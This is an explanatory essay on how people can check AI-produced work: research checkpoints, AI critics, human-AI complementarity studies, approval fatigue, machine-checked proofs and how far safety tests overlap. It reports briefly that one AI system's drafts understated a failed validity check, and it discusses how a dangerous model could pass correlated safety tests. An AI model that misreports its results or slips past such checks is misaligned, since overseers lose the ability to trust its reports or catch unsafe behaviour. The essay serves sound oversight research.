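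In one project, the AI system proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. A standard check in the fixed code showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which undermines the comparison. The system's early drafts understated the problem. The researcher at the last checkpoint could see the check's result as well as the draft, and refused to approve the study. Someone who had read only a well-written paper might have approved it.

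### Helping the person at the checkpoint

Where people do have to judge, AI can help them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

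On a wider range of tasks, the benefit almost disappears. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. After they set aside a group that was too easy for the AI model, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the majority vote of ordinary people recruited online was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3 percent. The study was much too small to establish this 0.4-point gain over the model alone.

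Choosing between people's answers and the model's could add little accuracy, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. Even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rule fell far short of that because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

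Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had answered wrongly. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The suggestions therefore gave little help when the model was wrong, which is when a human check matters most.

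For the second kind of help, the model split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from roughly 20 questions or fewer. Splitting the task made no difference on deception. For example, when an AI system had been chatting with a user about gardening, the model split the conversation into questions about gardening and none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

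The raters in this study were not experts. Specialists might overrule wrong suggestions more often, but their attention may also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly authorize an agent's actions stop looking closely at them. They also argue that people who hand their work to AI gradually lose the skills they need to check it. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for AI agents is uncertain. Still, approval fatigue is a reason to prefer a few important checkpoints, like the three in Zhu and colleagues' system, to a constant stream of requests. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long their researchers spent on each decision or whether the researchers became less careful over time.

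A developer can reduce over-reliance by having raters record their own judgment before they see the model's. It can also plant faults, as sensory panels and rating companies already do to test their judges, to see whether the people at a checkpoint are still paying attention.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Some work can be checked without anyone watching how it was done or even understanding the result. A formal proof, for example, is written in a language so precise that a program such as Lean can check every step against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, whether a professor or an AI model wrote it.

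On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A computer gets a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must find out whether the variables can be set to true or false to satisfy them all. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes about 2^*n* attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially with *n*, and the hypothesis was that this would be true of every method.

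The AI system found a method for solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. Computer scientists could accept the theorem without trusting either company's model or seeing its reasoning.

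This is a strong argument against the view that supervisors must understand how an AI system produces its work. It succeeds because the proof contains everything that determines whether the theorem is true, but the genuineness of a 1945 Mouton depends on where the wine came from, which nobody can determine from the liquid. The check also covers every step, whereas a food inspector samples a few units. And a developer can train a model hard against the checker without teaching it to write persuasive false proofs, because a false proof gets no reward unless it exploits a bug in the checker.

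People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For 3-SAT, much depends on how the statement defines a computing step. If multiplying two numbers counted as one step regardless of their length, an algorithm could do an enormous amount of work in a few multiplications of huge numbers. A theorem about such a machine could pass the checker but have no bearing on the hypothesis, which is about realistic computers. So someone who understands the subject has to read the definitions and look for extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the proof. The simpler proofs also help, because experts can see for themselves that the result holds in the intended sense.

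A true theorem may also be less useful than it sounds. An algorithm that took 2^(100*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than trying every combination only for problems with more than 2^100 variables, too many for any computer to store.

The same gap between the statement and the intention appears in software. A programmer can prove that a billing program correctly adds up every charge, and the proof will be valid even if the program leaves out refunds. Someone would still have to notice that the specification did not mention them.

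### Which check suits which task

AI tasks can be sorted by the best check available for them:

| Best available check | Examples | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A sound check of the outcome | Formal proofs, solutions to equations | Whether the formal statement matches the intention |
| A process open to inspection | Data analysis with fixed code, agents whose actions the computer logs | Which steps are critical, and whether the record is complete |
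| Assisted judgment | Code review, questions about long documents | When to overrule the AI helper |
| None of these | Whether a powerful new model is safe to release, research that relies on concepts no reviewer can follow | Nearly everything |

Ordinary software tests do not belong in the first row, because a wrong program can pass them. Most real projects belong in several rows. In a social science study, for example, a computer can repeat the calculations exactly, an expert with help can assess the method, and there may be no good check on whether the question was worth asking.

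Developers can sometimes move a task up the table, as Zhu and colleagues did when they replaced the model's own code with fixed code. Bowkis and colleagues explain that doing this is hard for the safety of a powerful model, because a developer cannot safely give the model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to test something else, such as its honesty in artificial situations, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about its behavior in real ones.

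Combining many such tests is less reassuring if they share a weakness. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all five only once in 100,000 times. But if they all share one weakness, a model that passes the first may also pass the rest, and its chance of passing all five could be as high as 10 percent. A person has to estimate how far the tests overlap, because no checker can do that.

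Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train models on tasks that people can judge and hope that the good behavior carries over to tasks they can't. They could also divide hard tasks into parts that people can judge, but then someone must combine the judgments and account for any errors those judgments share. The gardening conversations show another risk of dividing tasks, which is that people can answer every part correctly even though no one asked the question that mattered.
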